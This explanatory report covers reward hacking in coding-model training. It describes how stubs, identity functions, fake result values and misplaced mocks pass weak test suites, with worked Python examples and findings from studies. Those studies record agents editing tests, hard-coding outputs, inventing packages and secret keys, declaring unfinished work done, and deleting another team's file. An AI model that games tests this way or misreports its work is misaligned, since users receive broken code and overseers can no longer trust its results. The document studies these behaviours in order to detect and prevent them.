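# Stubs, mocks and trivial implementations that exploit weak test coverage

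## What are stubs, mocks and coverage, and how does a test suite become a reward?

A stub has the name and inputs of a real function but does little or none of its work. It may return a fixed value, return its input unchanged, or do nothing. Programmers write stubs as placeholders for code that does not exist yet. Tests are short programs that run code on chosen inputs and check the results, and a test suite is the collection of tests for one piece of software. A suite covers only the inputs that somebody thought to include, and some of its checks may be loose, so a stub can pass it.

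For a human programmer, a stub that passes weak tests is mostly a nuisance, since someone will notice the missing function as soon as they need it. It matters more when passing the tests is the goal. Developers now train large language models to program by having them write code, running tests on it, and reinforcing whatever passes, so a stub that passes gets the same reward as a finished program.

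### From test results to reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, produces an output. A reward function scores that output, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more probable. In coding tasks, the output is a program or a set of changes to an existing one, and the score comes from running tests. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, describe this as a standard way to make language models better at writing code.

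The reward function can be short enough to fit on half a page, as in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The function writes the candidate program into one file and the tests into another, then runs the Python testing tool pytest for up to three seconds. If pytest finishes with exit code zero, which means every test passed, the function returns 1.0. On any other exit code, or if time runs out, it returns 0.0. The training algorithm receives no other information about the program, including whether a reader would recognise it as a solution.

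Li and colleagues set out the arithmetic. Take a problem x with K tests, and let s₁, s₂ and so on up to s_K be 1 for each test that the program y passes and 0 for each that it fails. The pass rate is then

r(x, y) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K.

A binary reward is 1 if r = 1 and 0 otherwise. A pass-rate reward is r itself, so a program that passes two tests out of three earns two thirds. Either one can serve as the reward R(x, y), and training looks for the model parameters θ that maximise

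J(θ) = E[R(x, y)],

the average reward over problems x and over the programs y that the policy writes for them. The problem statement affects what the policy writes, but once the program exists, only the tests affect what it earns.

When no program passes every test on a hard problem, a binary reward gives the training algorithm nothing to learn from, while a pass-rate reward can still give partial credit. Li and colleagues compared the two rewards on three base models and found no reliable advantage for partial credit. Their main comparison used a seven-billion-parameter model and group-relative training, which scores each program against others written for the same problem. The model solved 40.6% of new problems at the first attempt after training with the binary reward, and 40.9% with the pass-rate reward. With sixteen attempts per problem, it solved 57.6% and 55.6% respectively. One reason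 they give is that a program can reach a high pass rate through shortcuts, such as code fitted to the particular tests, while a nearly correct program may score badly.

All-or-nothing scoring also appears in recent training on larger tasks, where the policy acts as an agent that reads files, runs commands and edits a whole codebase inside an isolated container. In the training recipe *Rufus-Air* (2026), an attempt runs to tens or hundreds of such actions. The environment then uploads the tests, runs them against the final state of the container, and returns 1.0 if all pass and 0.0 otherwise. *CodeMidas* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same arrangement for 5,545 tasks built from 3,185 open-source codebases. Its pipeline deletes a working feature, gives the policy a description of it, and keeps the tests out of the container until grading.

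Repository tasks often have two groups of tests. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), "fail-to-pass" tests check the requested change. They fail on the original code and pass once the task author's solution is applied. "Pass-to-pass" tests pass both before and after the solution is applied, and are used to detect whether a change breaks existing behavior.

The policy can't read hidden tests, but they still set the reward, so over many attempts training favours whatever passes them. Held-out tests, which are easily confused with hidden tests, check the same task, but the policy neither sees them nor is rewarded for passing them. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gives each of its 30 programming tasks a visible suite for the agent to work towards and a held-out suite used only to evaluate the result.

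Builders of such tasks do check their tests. Ye and colleagues run every suite in six fresh containers, and it must fail in the two that hold the unfinished code and pass in the four that hold the original solution. This rules out suites that accept the unfinished code, but a suite could still accept a partial solution, such as a stub. They therefore also have a coding agent attempt each task four times and a second agent review the attempts, and they discard a task if the review finds a wrong implementation that passed.

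### A function, three tests and a stub that passes them

A small example shows how a suite can accept both a full solution and a stub. The function `dedupe(xs)` must remove repeated items from a list and keep the order in which items first appeared, so that `[3, 1, 3, 2, 1]` becomes `[3, 1, 2]`. That sentence is the specification, the full statement of what the program should do. Here is a correct implementation, the reference:

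```python
def dedupe(xs):
    seen = set()
    out = []
    for x in xs:
        if x not in seen:
            seen.add(x)
            out.append(x)
    return out
```

The function walks through the list, uses `seen` to remember which items have already come up, and adds an item to `out` only on its first appearance. Three tests accompany it:

```python
assert dedupe([]) == []
assert dedupe([1, 2, 3]) == [1, 2, 3]
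assert set(dedupe([4, 4, 5])) == {4, 5}
```

The tests look sensible. They try an empty list, a list without repeats and a list with one repeat. They also do well on coverage, the usual measure of how thorough a suite is. Coverage is the share of the code that runs during the tests, and it has a weaker version, line coverage, and a stronger one, branch coverage. *Branch coverage measurement*, a page in the documentation of the widely used Python tool coverage.py, illustrates the difference with a function that sets `y = 10` if its input `x` is true and then returns `y`. A single call with the input 1 runs every line, so line coverage is complete. But the condition was never false, so branch coverage flags the jump past the assignment as untested. Taking that jump would crash the function, because `y` would have no value.

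The three tests for `dedupe` achieve full line and branch coverage in both versions. With the empty list, execution skips the loop body and goes straight to `return out`. With `[1, 2, 3]`, it enters the loop, and the condition is true each time. In `[4, 4, 5]`, the second 4 is already in `seen`, so the condition is false and the loop moves on.

Now replace the whole body with one line:

```python
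def dedupe(xs):
    return xs
```

This is an identity stub: it returns its input unchanged and removes nothing. It passes all three tests.

| Input | Reference returns | Stub returns | What the test compares | Stub passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `[]` | `[]` | `[]` | the list | yes |
| `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | `[1, 2, 3]` | the list | yes |
| `[4, 4, 5]` | `[4, 5]` | `[4, 4, 5]` | the set of its items | yes |

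The first two inputs contain no repeats, so the stub is correct to return them unchanged. The third input does contain a repeat, so the stub's output is wrong. But the test converts the output to a Python set, which holds each item only once. This removes the extra 4 before the comparison, and the test passes. The binary reward and the pass-rate reward are both 1. A cruder stub, `return []`, would pass only the first test, giving a pass-rate reward of one third and a binary reward of 0.

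Coverage does not reveal the problem here because it records which code ran, whether or not anything checked the result. Measuring it on the stub instead of the reference would also give 100%, because the stub has only one line to run.

The weakness is in the oracle, the part of a test that determines whether the observed behaviour is right. In everyday tests, the oracle is usually an assertion like the three above. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines an oracle as a partial function from observed behaviour to true or false, where "partial" means that it returns a result for some behaviours but not others. The paper compares this with a hypothetical "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, which is unavailable except in trivial cases. A real oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything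 that is right. The third assertion is complete, since any correct `dedupe` passes it, but it is not sound, because it accepts `[4, 4, 5]`. Changing it to `dedupe([4, 4, 5]) == [4, 5]` would reject the stub with the same input and the same coverage.

A program is *plausible* if it passes the given tests and *correct* if it meets the specification. The identity stub, `return xs`, is plausible but incorrect. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) draws this distinction for automatic program repair tools, but with a slightly stricter definition of plausible, which requires a patch to produce the right output for every input in the suite. The stub doesn't meet that definition, since its output for `[4, 4, 5]` is wrong. Qi and colleagues call the kind of test it passes a "weak proxy", meaning one that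 checks some property looser than correct output. In the suites they studied, that property was often only that the program had ended without an error code.

### When passing counts as reward hacking

Reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) makes this measurable. In the paper's training environment, the policy must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target value, and it submits its answer as code with a test file. The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression reaches the target using each of the original numbers once; the researchers compute it separately and don't use it in training. An attempt is reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0.

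The identity stub fits that definition, but so would an honest mistake that three thin tests failed to catch, because the definition refers only to outcomes, not intention. The distinction makes little difference to training, since the algorithm receives the same reward of 1 and reinforces the program either way. It matters a good deal when judging a model's character, and a passing stub alone is not enough to establish intent.

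Khalifa and colleagues chose arithmetic because they can compute the true reward easily and exactly. Nobody can do that for most software, so developers rely on tests.

A policy that submits `return xs` leaves the tests unchanged. Editing the tests, looking up the expected outputs and exiting the test process early are different ways of cheating. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) also separates test modification and hardcoded outputs from "coverage gaming", where a program implements only the code paths that the tests run.

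### Stubs and mocks as ordinary tools

Stubs have legitimate uses. A programmer who builds a large system from the outside in needs something to call before the inner parts exist, and a stub with the right name and a hard-coded return value lets the rest of the program run. *Test Double Patterns* (Meszaros, 2007) describes this as normal in test-driven development, where programmers write the tests first and gradually turn the stubs into real classes. The starting code that Zhao and colleagues give to agents also consists of stubs.

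Mocks solve a different problem. Suppose a function charges a customer's credit card through a bank's service. A test that called the real service would spend money, would take time, and would fail whenever the bank was offline. So the programmer swaps in an object that accepts the same calls and merely acts as the bank for the length of the test. Meszaros calls such a stand-in a test double, after the stunt double in films, and sorts test doubles into five kinds:

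- A *dummy* fills a required slot in a function call and is never used.
- A *stub* returns preset answers or raises preset errors, so that the test can steer the code down a chosen path.
- A *spy* does what a stub does and also records the calls it receives, for the test to inspect afterwards.
- A *mock* checks that the code makes the calls the test expects of it.
- A *fake* is a simpler working version of the real thing, such as a table in memory in place of a database.

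Few programmers keep to these distinctions. Hora and Robbes (2026) note in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* that developers commonly use "mock" for all of these stand-ins, and they do the same. This report also follows that usage and reserves "stub" for a placeholder body that stands where a real implementation should be. Hora and Robbes examined commits (recorded code changes) from 2025 in 2,168 repositories and found that 44,900 of the 169,361 commits that touched test files, more than a quarter, added a mock. As an example of the benefits, Meszaros reports that replacing database access with tables in memory made one project's tests run 50 times faster.

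The practice is sound only if stand-ins replace the things around the component under test, and not the component itself, whose behaviour the test is supposed to check. In the credit card example, the bank's service may be a mock, but the function that decides how much to charge must be the real one. Meszaros lists replacing part of the code under test as a common mistake among people new to the technique, who end up testing "the wrong software". Meszaros also advises keeping at least one test that runs the component with no stand-ins.

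## What forms does such code take, and how often has each been seen?

The identity stub for `dedupe` is one of several kinds of code that can pass a weak test suite. They range from code that ignores its input and does nothing to code that works correctly, but only for the kinds of input the tests cover.

### Six forms

A *constant return* gives the same value for every input. If that value is the usual blank for its type, such as `0`, `False` or an empty list, programmers also call it a default return. The function below should check whether a credit card number is valid, which means computing a checksum from its digits:

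```python
def is_valid_card(number):
    return True

assert is_valid_card("4111111111111111")
```

The only test uses a valid number, so `True` happens to be the right answer. A test with an invalid number would expose the stub.

An *empty body* does nothing at all. It can stand in for functions that programmers call for their effect and not for a returned value:

```python
def delete_account(user_id):
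    pass

delete_account(42)
```

This test passes as long as nothing crashes, whether or not account 42 still exists. GPU programs that compute nothing are in the same category.

An *identity function* returns its input unchanged, like the `dedupe` stub. It has the best chance of passing where the right output resembles the input, as with sorting or cleaning data. It can also come in pairs:

```python
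def compress(data):
    return data

def decompress(data):
    return data

assert decompress(compress(b"hello hello")) == b"hello hello"
```

The test reasonably requires decompression to restore the original data. But this pair of compress and decompress functions would pass for any input, so adding more inputs wouldn't help. The suite also needs to check that the compressed data is smaller than the original.

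A *placeholder that imitates a result* is a constant return with a value chosen to look like the output of real work:

```python
def evaluate(model, dataset):
    return {"accuracy": 0.91, "loss": 0.27}

score = evaluate(model, dataset)
assert 0 <= score["accuracy"] <= 1
```

An accuracy of 0 would pass the same test, but a person who saw it would suspect a fault, whereas they could copy 0.91 into a report without questioning it.

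These four forms are all hollow implementations, because they pass the tests and contain no real logic for the task. An *over-simple method* does use its input, but in a way that could never do the job in general:

```python
def is_spam(message):
    return "free" in message.lower()

assert is_spam("Claim your FREE prize")
assert not is_spam("Lunch at noon?")
```

A *partial implementation* has real logic, but only for the behaviour that the tests exercise:

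```python
def days_in_month(year, month):
    if month == 2:
        return 28
    return 30 if month in (4, 6, 9, 11) else 31

assert days_in_month(2023, 2) == 28
assert days_in_month(2023, 4) == 30
```

This function takes the year as an input but never uses it, so it ignores leap years. It gives the wrong result for February 2024, although it is right for every month of 2023.

Hard-coding is closely related to the six forms above, but unlike them it requires knowing what the tests contain, because a hard-coded program recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers from a list. A policy that submits `return True` can sometimes earn the full reward even when the tests are hidden.

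### How researchers classify them

These forms have no standard names. Deshpande and colleagues list 54 ways of cheating in TRACE, a benchmark that measures how well language models spot reward hacking in records of coding sessions. Four of the five entries in their "coverage gaming" group describe partial implementations: writing only the code paths that the tests run, removing branches that no test reaches, ignoring untested edge cases, and leaving out error handling that no test triggers. The other is dead code insertion, adding unused code to make a program look more complete. For example, an agent could write a full checksum routine above `return True` and never call it. Dead code doesn't change what the program does, so it can only mislead a person or tool that reads the source.

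The coverage gaming group has no entry for a plain stub, but *Terminal Wrench* (Bercovich, Segal and colleagues, 2026) does. It collects successful cheats on tasks that agents perform on the command line. The largest of its eleven categories, "hollow-implementation", covers solutions that pass with no real logic. "Algorithmic-simplification" covers trivially simple methods that happen to pass, and "keyword-gaming" covers dead code that satisfies checks which read the source without running it.

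The two schemes match the six forms only roughly:

| Form | TRACE | Terminal Wrench |
|---|---|---|
| Constant return, empty body, identity function | no close match | hollow-implementation |
| Placeholder that imitates a result | hardcoded outputs, if the values come from the tests | output-spoofing, hollow-implementation |
| Over-simple method | no close match | algorithmic-simplification |
| Partial implementation | four entries under coverage gaming | no close match |
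| Dead code for appearance | dead code insertion | keyword-gaming |

TRACE doesn't measure how common any of these forms is, because Deshpande and colleagues told Claude Opus 4.5 which kind of cheating to include when it wrote the sessions. Three software engineers then reviewed the sessions. Of the 517 that were kept, 268 contain a hack, but that proportion reflects how the researchers built the benchmark.

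### Counts from agents told to cheat

Terminal Wrench contains cheats that agents carried out. Bercovich and colleagues found hollow implementations in 2,243 of 3,632 successful hacks (62%), algorithmic simplification in 339, and keyword-gaming in 312.

The 62% is a share of successful cheats by agents that were told to cheat, on tasks selected because cheating works on them. It is therefore very weak evidence of how often an agent with ordinary instructions writes a stub. The researchers started with 1,860 tasks from five public benchmarks and added a prompt to each, telling the agent to look for ways to pass the checks without solving the task as intended. In more than 40,000 attempts, agents cheated successfully on 395 tasks, and further attempts confirmed 331 of these. Three models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) then made 6,289 attempts, of which 3,632 were hacks, 1,216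 were legitimate solutions and 1,441 earned no reward.

The categories also overlap. The counts for all eleven add up to 6,447, or about 1.8 labels per hack. For instance, a hack that swaps a system program for a fake one could be labeled both as tampering with system files and as a hollow implementation, since it doesn't solve the task. Many of the 2,243 are therefore probably parts of a more elaborate cheat and not plain stubs like `return True`.

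The models also differed in how often they followed the instruction. Claude Opus 4.6 solved the task legitimately in 1,027 of its 2,462 attempts, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 38 of 2,163. Gemini produced 41% of the hacks, so the totals depend heavily on the kinds of hack it used.

In the dataset, agents could cheat on at least 18% of the original tasks, and the successful cheats usually involved no real solution.

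Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, also invited shortcuts but got a very different mix. They collected 173,561 attempts at programming-contest problems by Qwen3-8B, a small model. In one setting, the model could edit both its solution and the test file, and in the other, only its solution. In both, they told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and in the solution-only setting they added that printing the expected outputs directly would count as success. GPT-5.4 judged most of the attempts, and a fixed rule labelled the rest.

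| Shortcut | Editable tests (71,817 attempts) | Read-only tests (101,744 attempts) |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting, weakening or rewriting tests | 13,216 | – |
| Printing the expected outputs | 81 | 11,937 |
| Special-casing the test inputs, with general code for the rest | 95 | 8,850 |
| Bypassing the check, for example by exiting early | 89 | – |

When the model could change the tests, 98% of its shortcuts did so. When it couldn't, it turned to the expected outputs.

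There is no category for stubs here. A likely reason is that contest tests compare a program's printed output with an exact answer, so a program that prints nothing or repeats its input will rarely pass. If a program passes by printing a constant, that constant is the expected output, so it counts as hard-coding. Terminal Wrench probably leaves more room for hollow solutions because tasks such as configuring a service or training a model are harder to check by exact comparison.

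### Rates without an instruction to cheat

Jiang and colleagues also ran their read-only setting with a neutral prompt, which asked the model to make the tests pass and did not mention shortcuts. The model took a shortcut in 37 of 4,000 attempts, or 0.9%, compared with about 22% on the same problems under the original prompt. It special-cased the test inputs in 28 of the 37 and hard-coded the outputs in nine.

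In the editable setting, the shortcut rate barely changed when the researchers removed the words "by any means necessary" from the prompt. The model still took a shortcut in 593 of 3,040 attempts (19.5%), nearly always by editing the tests. That prompt was less neutral, though, because it still gave passing the tests as the model's only goal and said that it could edit both files. Even so, the gap between 0.9% and 19.5% suggests that the rate depends heavily on which shortcuts are available.

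Larger models can also cheat often without being explicitly told to. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments on 20,111 agents built on six frontier models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any other agent's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. These figures cover all kinds of cheating, not only stubs.

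Evidence from everyday use points to lower rates, but it measures a different behaviour. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, analysed 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce. One behaviour it covers is "overselling", which includes declaring incomplete tasks finished, overstating certainty and concealing errors. In one session, an agent failed to convert a test to a new format, deleted it, then announced that the tests had been converted. A language model judge found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work.

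Reporting a stub as finished would be one of several ways an agent can oversell its work. Such stubs could be more common than the 1.8% figure, because "severe" covers only flagrant cases and those with serious consequences.

The broadest current comparison between models is Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company launched in December 2026. Its reward-hacking benchmark gives agents ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and reports the share of runs in which they cheat. The spread between models is very wide:

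| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Small differences in this table mean little. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which runs almost from GPT-6.2 Sol's rate to Gemini 4 Neon's. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large for this uncertainty to explain.

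The benchmark also covers much more than code that does no work. Faisal describes three kinds of cheating: tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. A model's overall cheating rate therefore doesn't measure how often it writes stubs.

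### Hack, unfinished work or honest error?

All of these counts depend on what the person or model applying the labels treats as a hack. Four cases show how much room there is for disagreement:

- **Disclosed stub.** An agent runs out of time and leaves `return True` in `is_valid_card`, under a comment that reads "TODO: add checksum". It tells the user that card validation doesn't work yet.
- **Undisclosed stub.** An agent leaves the same line of code and tells the user that card validation is finished.
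- **Honest error.** An agent writes `days_in_month`, forgets about leap years, sees the tests pass and reports that the work is done.
- **First step.** A programmer who writes tests first makes a single test for `is_valid_card` pass with `return True`. The programmer then adds a test with an invalid number, which forces a real checksum.

Researchers could define a hack by outcome, as code that passes the tests without doing the task. They could also define it by disclosure, as code that the agent presents as finished while knowing that it isn't, or by intent, as code that the agent wrote to pass the tests instead of doing the task.

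| Case | Hack by outcome? | Hack by disclosure? | Hack by intent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed stub | yes | no | no, if time simply ran out |
| Undisclosed stub | yes | yes | depends on why the agent wrote it |
| Honest error | yes | no | no |
| First step | yes, if grading happens at that point | no | no, since the real code follows |

**Outcome** is the easiest of these to measure because it doesn't require knowing what the agent was thinking. Khalifa and colleagues used it for their arithmetic tasks. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026), which combines eleven public datasets of reward hacking, also defines the term by whether behaviour satisfies the evaluation without fulfilling the task.

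But this definition also counts honest mistakes. In Jiang and colleagues' first round of labelling, a judge examined 41,252 read-only attempts that had passed the visible tests. It classed 16,490 as hard-coding or special-casing, and another 8,354 as honest but wrong. Honest mistakes therefore made up about a third of these two groups combined, even though the prompt invited cheating. With a neutral prompt, the share would presumably be much higher.

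Identifying cheating by its outcome also misses cheating that fails. In the editable setting, the model took a shortcut in 13,481 attempts, but it passed the visible tests and failed the hidden ones in only 627 of them. Many of the others were failed attempts to cheat, such as emptying the test file without writing a solution. Jiang and colleagues argue that training should discourage those attempts as well, so their main label depends on evidence of a shortcut in the final files, whether or not the shortcut worked.

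Judging by **intent** matches the everyday meaning of cheating and excuses honest mistakes. Intent also helps predict what a model will do elsewhere, since a model that deliberately games one check may well game others. But it is hard to observe. Bercovich and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score records of hacks and of legitimate work for suspicion. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of the legitimate records, it caught 82% of the hacks when it could read the agent's reasoning, and 44% when it could see only the actions and their results. When the researchers kept the reasoning but removed open mentions of hacking, algorithmic simplification became the hardest category to detect.

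A deeper objection to defining hacks by intent is that a policy could write stubs with no plan to fool anyone. If training had rewarded it for stubs thousands of times, it could write them out of something like habit. The definition would exclude all of those stubs, even though faulty rewards had produced them.

**Disclosure** is a more practical definition for agents at work, because the user can act on what the agent reports. If the agent doesn't disclose a stub, the stub may end up in a running product instead of just taking some of the user's time. The definition is weaker in training, because rewards based on tests don't depend on what the agent says about its work. A policy trained on them could disclose every stub and still leave the work undone.

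Disclosure also protects only users who understand what they are told. Deshpande and colleagues found that language models used to detect hacks tended not to flag them when the agent had been open about the shortcut or the user had accepted the result. The researchers count these as mistakes, since a user may accept a hack without recognising it.

Outcome is the measure that matters for designing a reward, though disclosure is usually a better guide when judging a deployed agent. In test-driven development, a human programmer can start with a trivial implementation because they go on to write the next test. In training, the test suite is already written, so if `return True` passes it, training does not reward the policy for implementing anything more.

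The form of the code also affects how easily a reader can infer the agent's intent. A hollow implementation is rarely an honest error, because nobody who understands the task would believe that `return True` checks a card number. It is usually either unfinished work or a hack, and the agent's report helps to separate the two. A partial implementation is much harder to judge. An agent that forgot about leap years does not know it has anything to disclose, and it may write the same code as an agent that left them out because no test covered them.

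## How can a mock make a test pass when the real code does not work?

In the examples so far, the program did too little and the tests were too weak to detect it. A test can also pass because it runs a mock in place of the code it is supposed to check. The real code may then be a stub or missing.

### A sound mock and a faulty one

Suppose an online shop has a `checkout` function that adds up a cart and asks a payment service for the money:

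```python
def checkout(cart, payments):
    total = sum(item["price"] * item["quantity"] for item in cart)
    if payments.charge(total):
        return {"status": "paid", "total": total}
    return {"status": "declined", "total": total}
```

A programmer can test this with a mocked payment service:

```python
from unittest.mock import Mock

cart = [{"price": 20, "quantity": 2}, {"price": 5, "quantity": 1}]

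def test_checkout():
    payments = Mock()
    payments.charge.return_value = True

    receipt = checkout(cart, payments)

    assert receipt == {"status": "paid", "total": 45}
    payments.charge.assert_called_once_with(45)
```

`Mock()` creates an object that accepts any call, and the next line makes its `charge` method return `True`, as if the bank had approved the payment. The real `checkout` calculates the total, passes 45 to the mock and builds a receipt. The first assertion checks the receipt, and the second checks that `checkout` called `charge` with 45 exactly once. A stub that returned a paid receipt for 45 would pass the first assertion but fail the second, because it never calls `charge`.

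Checking the calls can also expose faults that leave the result unchanged. *Executable but Unfaithful* (Ning, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a payment function that may contact the bank up to three times, but should retry only after a timeout. The mock bank times out once and then approves. A faulty version makes a third request after the approval but still returns the right answer, so only a check for exactly two calls reveals the fault.

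Now suppose the programmer replaces `checkout` itself:

```python
def test_checkout():
    checkout = Mock(return_value={"status": "paid", "total": 45})

    receipt = checkout(cart, Mock())

    assert receipt == {"status": "paid", "total": 45}
```

Inside this test, `checkout` refers to the mock, which ignores the cart and returns the receipt the programmer gave it two lines earlier. The assertion compares that receipt with an identical one, so the test can fail only if the programmer types two different receipts. It would pass with an empty cart or if somebody deleted the real function.

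Coverage helps here, unlike with the `dedupe` stub. This test never runs the real `checkout`, so a coverage report would mark its lines as uncovered unless another test runs them.

### When the dependency does the work

It is harder to spot the problem when the test runs a real function but mocks the part that matters:

```python
def discounted_price(price, code, discounts):
    return price * (1 - discounts.rate_for(code))

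def test_expired_code_gives_no_discount():
    discounts = Mock()
    discounts.rate_for.return_value = 0
    assert discounted_price(100, "SUMMER2020", discounts) == 100
```

The test is supposed to check that an expired code gives no discount, but the mock replaces `rate_for`, the method that decides whether a code has expired. The test covers every line of the real `discounted_price`, and the arithmetic there is correct, but the test would still pass if the real `rate_for` accepted expired codes.

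The same mock would be fine in a test of the arithmetic alone. Whether a mock is sound depends on what the test is meant to check, so a tool that only counts mocks can't determine whether they are sound. A sound mock can also become misleading if the real service changes and nobody updates the mock.

One remedy is to test the real `rate_for` separately. *Improving LLM-Driven Test Generation by Learning from Mocking Information* (2026) presents MockMill, a tool that partly automates this. It finds components that existing tests replace with mocks, collects the answers those tests gave the mocks, and passes them to a language model, which writes tests for the real components. In the discount example, it could turn the mocked answer of 0 into a test that the real `rate_for` returns 0 for an expired code. But MockMill also repairs its tests until they run successfully, so if the real method is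 faulty, the repair may change the test to accept the faulty result.

### An assertion that never ran

A mock can also hide missing code when it contains the test's only assertion. *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues, 2018) describes such a case in aws-sdk-java, Amazon's Java toolkit for using its cloud services. The researchers found it while looking for methods they could empty without making any test fail.

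The method, `prepareSocket`, sets up a network connection. Among other things, it should call `setEnabledProtocols` on the connection's socket to choose the permitted security protocols. Four tests ran the method with a mocked socket, and they all followed the same pattern. In Python, it would look roughly like this:

```python
class MockSocket:
    def set_enabled_protocols(self, protocols):
        assert protocols == EXPECTED

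def test_prepare_socket():
    prepare_socket(MockSocket())
```

If `prepare_socket` chooses the wrong protocols, the assertion fails. But if `prepare_socket` is empty, nothing calls `set_enabled_protocols`, so the assertion never runs. A test passes if no assertion fails, and all four tests passed when the researchers emptied the method.

They fixed this by moving the assertion out of the mock:

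```python
class MockSocket:
    protocols = None

    def set_enabled_protocols(self, protocols):
        self.protocols = protocols

def test_prepare_socket():
    socket = MockSocket()
    prepare_socket(socket)
    assert socket.protocols == EXPECTED
```

The mock now only records what it receives, and the test checks the record after `prepare_socket` finishes. If the method does nothing, the record stays `None` and the test fails. Amazon's developers accepted the change.

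The original tests were written before coding agents existed, so this is an ordinary human mistake. But if the tests had been used as a reward, an empty `prepareSocket` would have received the full reward.

### Invented data in the program itself

Mocks normally exist only while tests run. A related shortcut puts the stand-in into the program, where it remains after testing:

```python
def exchange_rate(currency):
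    try:
        return rates_service.latest(currency)
    except ConnectionError:
        return 1.08

assert exchange_rate("USD") > 0
```

If the test environment has no internet access, this function always returns 1.08 and the test passes. If the rates service failed in a live shop, the shop would convert prices at this invented rate without reporting an error. An acceptable fallback would be to return the last real rate with its date, or to report that no rate is available.

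Agents sometimes invent whole packages in this way. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (Matter, 2026), a report from Uppsala University, describes experiments with small codebases that needed a package the agents had no legitimate way to obtain. In one case, the package was on a company's private server. The agents had to set up each codebase so that its tests ran and passed. No honest setup could achieve this, so a pass meant that the agent had written a replacement package or changed the tests. Without added safeguards, Qwen3.5-Plus and GPT-5.6 Luna each got the tests to pass in 16 of 16 runs.

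In another experiment, Matter added a test to nonebot2, a real project. The test checked a message's signature using a secret key that was not in the codebase. The agent searched for the key, tried to guess it and finally made one up. It then wrote a package that returned the invented key, and changed the expected signature in the test to match.

Matter deliberately chose impossible tasks, so these results don't show how often agents invent dependencies in everyday work. They also count hacks by outcome, so they include any agent that openly described its replacement package to the user.

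Rules against the practice had mixed results. A prompt that explicitly banned replacement packages in SetupX, an existing setup agent, reduced the rate from 16 of 16 runs to 15 of 24. Some agents mentioned the ban and then argued that it didn't apply. One wrote, "This is the expected environment setup, not a test workaround."

Matter also built a simpler agent to compare several safeguards:

| Safeguard | Qwen3.5-Plus: runs with cheating | GPT-5.6 Luna: runs with cheating |
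|---|---|---|
| None | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Tool for reporting problems | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| General policy against reward hacking | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Policy and reporting tool | 16 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
| Policy that also bans replacement packages, and reporting tool | 2 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Ban in the prompt, reporting tool, and run ends after a report | 0 of 16 | 0 of 16 |

The agents apparently needed both a specific ban and an acceptable way to stop. The last safeguard also worked in SetupX once the agent could report problems through a proper tool call. Repo2Run, a second existing agent, still cheated in 13 of 16 runs after the same change. The number fell to zero only after Matter also replaced Repo2Run's prompt and removed its repeated reminders to pass the tests. With 16 runs per condition, chance could explain small differences but not the contrast between 16 and 0.

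### When can a mock affect the reward?

This depends on who writes the tests that determine the reward, and on where the mock or other stand-in is:

| Tests that set the reward | Mock in tests the agent wrote | Mock in tests the grader supplied | Stand-in inside the program or its environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden tests | no effect | can reward a stub, if it replaces code the agent had to write | can earn reward, if it happens to satisfy the tests |
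| Visible tests the agent can't change | no effect | same, and the agent can see which code it replaces | can earn reward, and the agent can fit it to the tests |
| Tests the agent writes itself | can earn full reward for no work | none supplied | can earn reward |

With **hidden tests**, the main risk is the grader's own mocks. Suppose an agent has to build the shop's discount system, and the hidden suite includes the expired-code test above. If no other test runs the real `rate_for`, the agent can leave it as a stub without failing any test.

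An agent that can see the tests could find that they always mock `rate_for` and deliberately skip that method. Locking the test files might not prevent other tricks, because pytest automatically loads setup files named `conftest.py`. An agent that can add one may be able to replace the component under test without editing any test. Models may need some practice to find exploits that involve mocks. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, reports that two models showed some ability to find a type called "mock functionality replacement" only after fine-tuning on other exploits.

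When the reward depends on tests the agent writes itself, the faulty `test_checkout` above is enough to earn the reward. This kind of reward needs a separate check that the tests can fail when the code is wrong.

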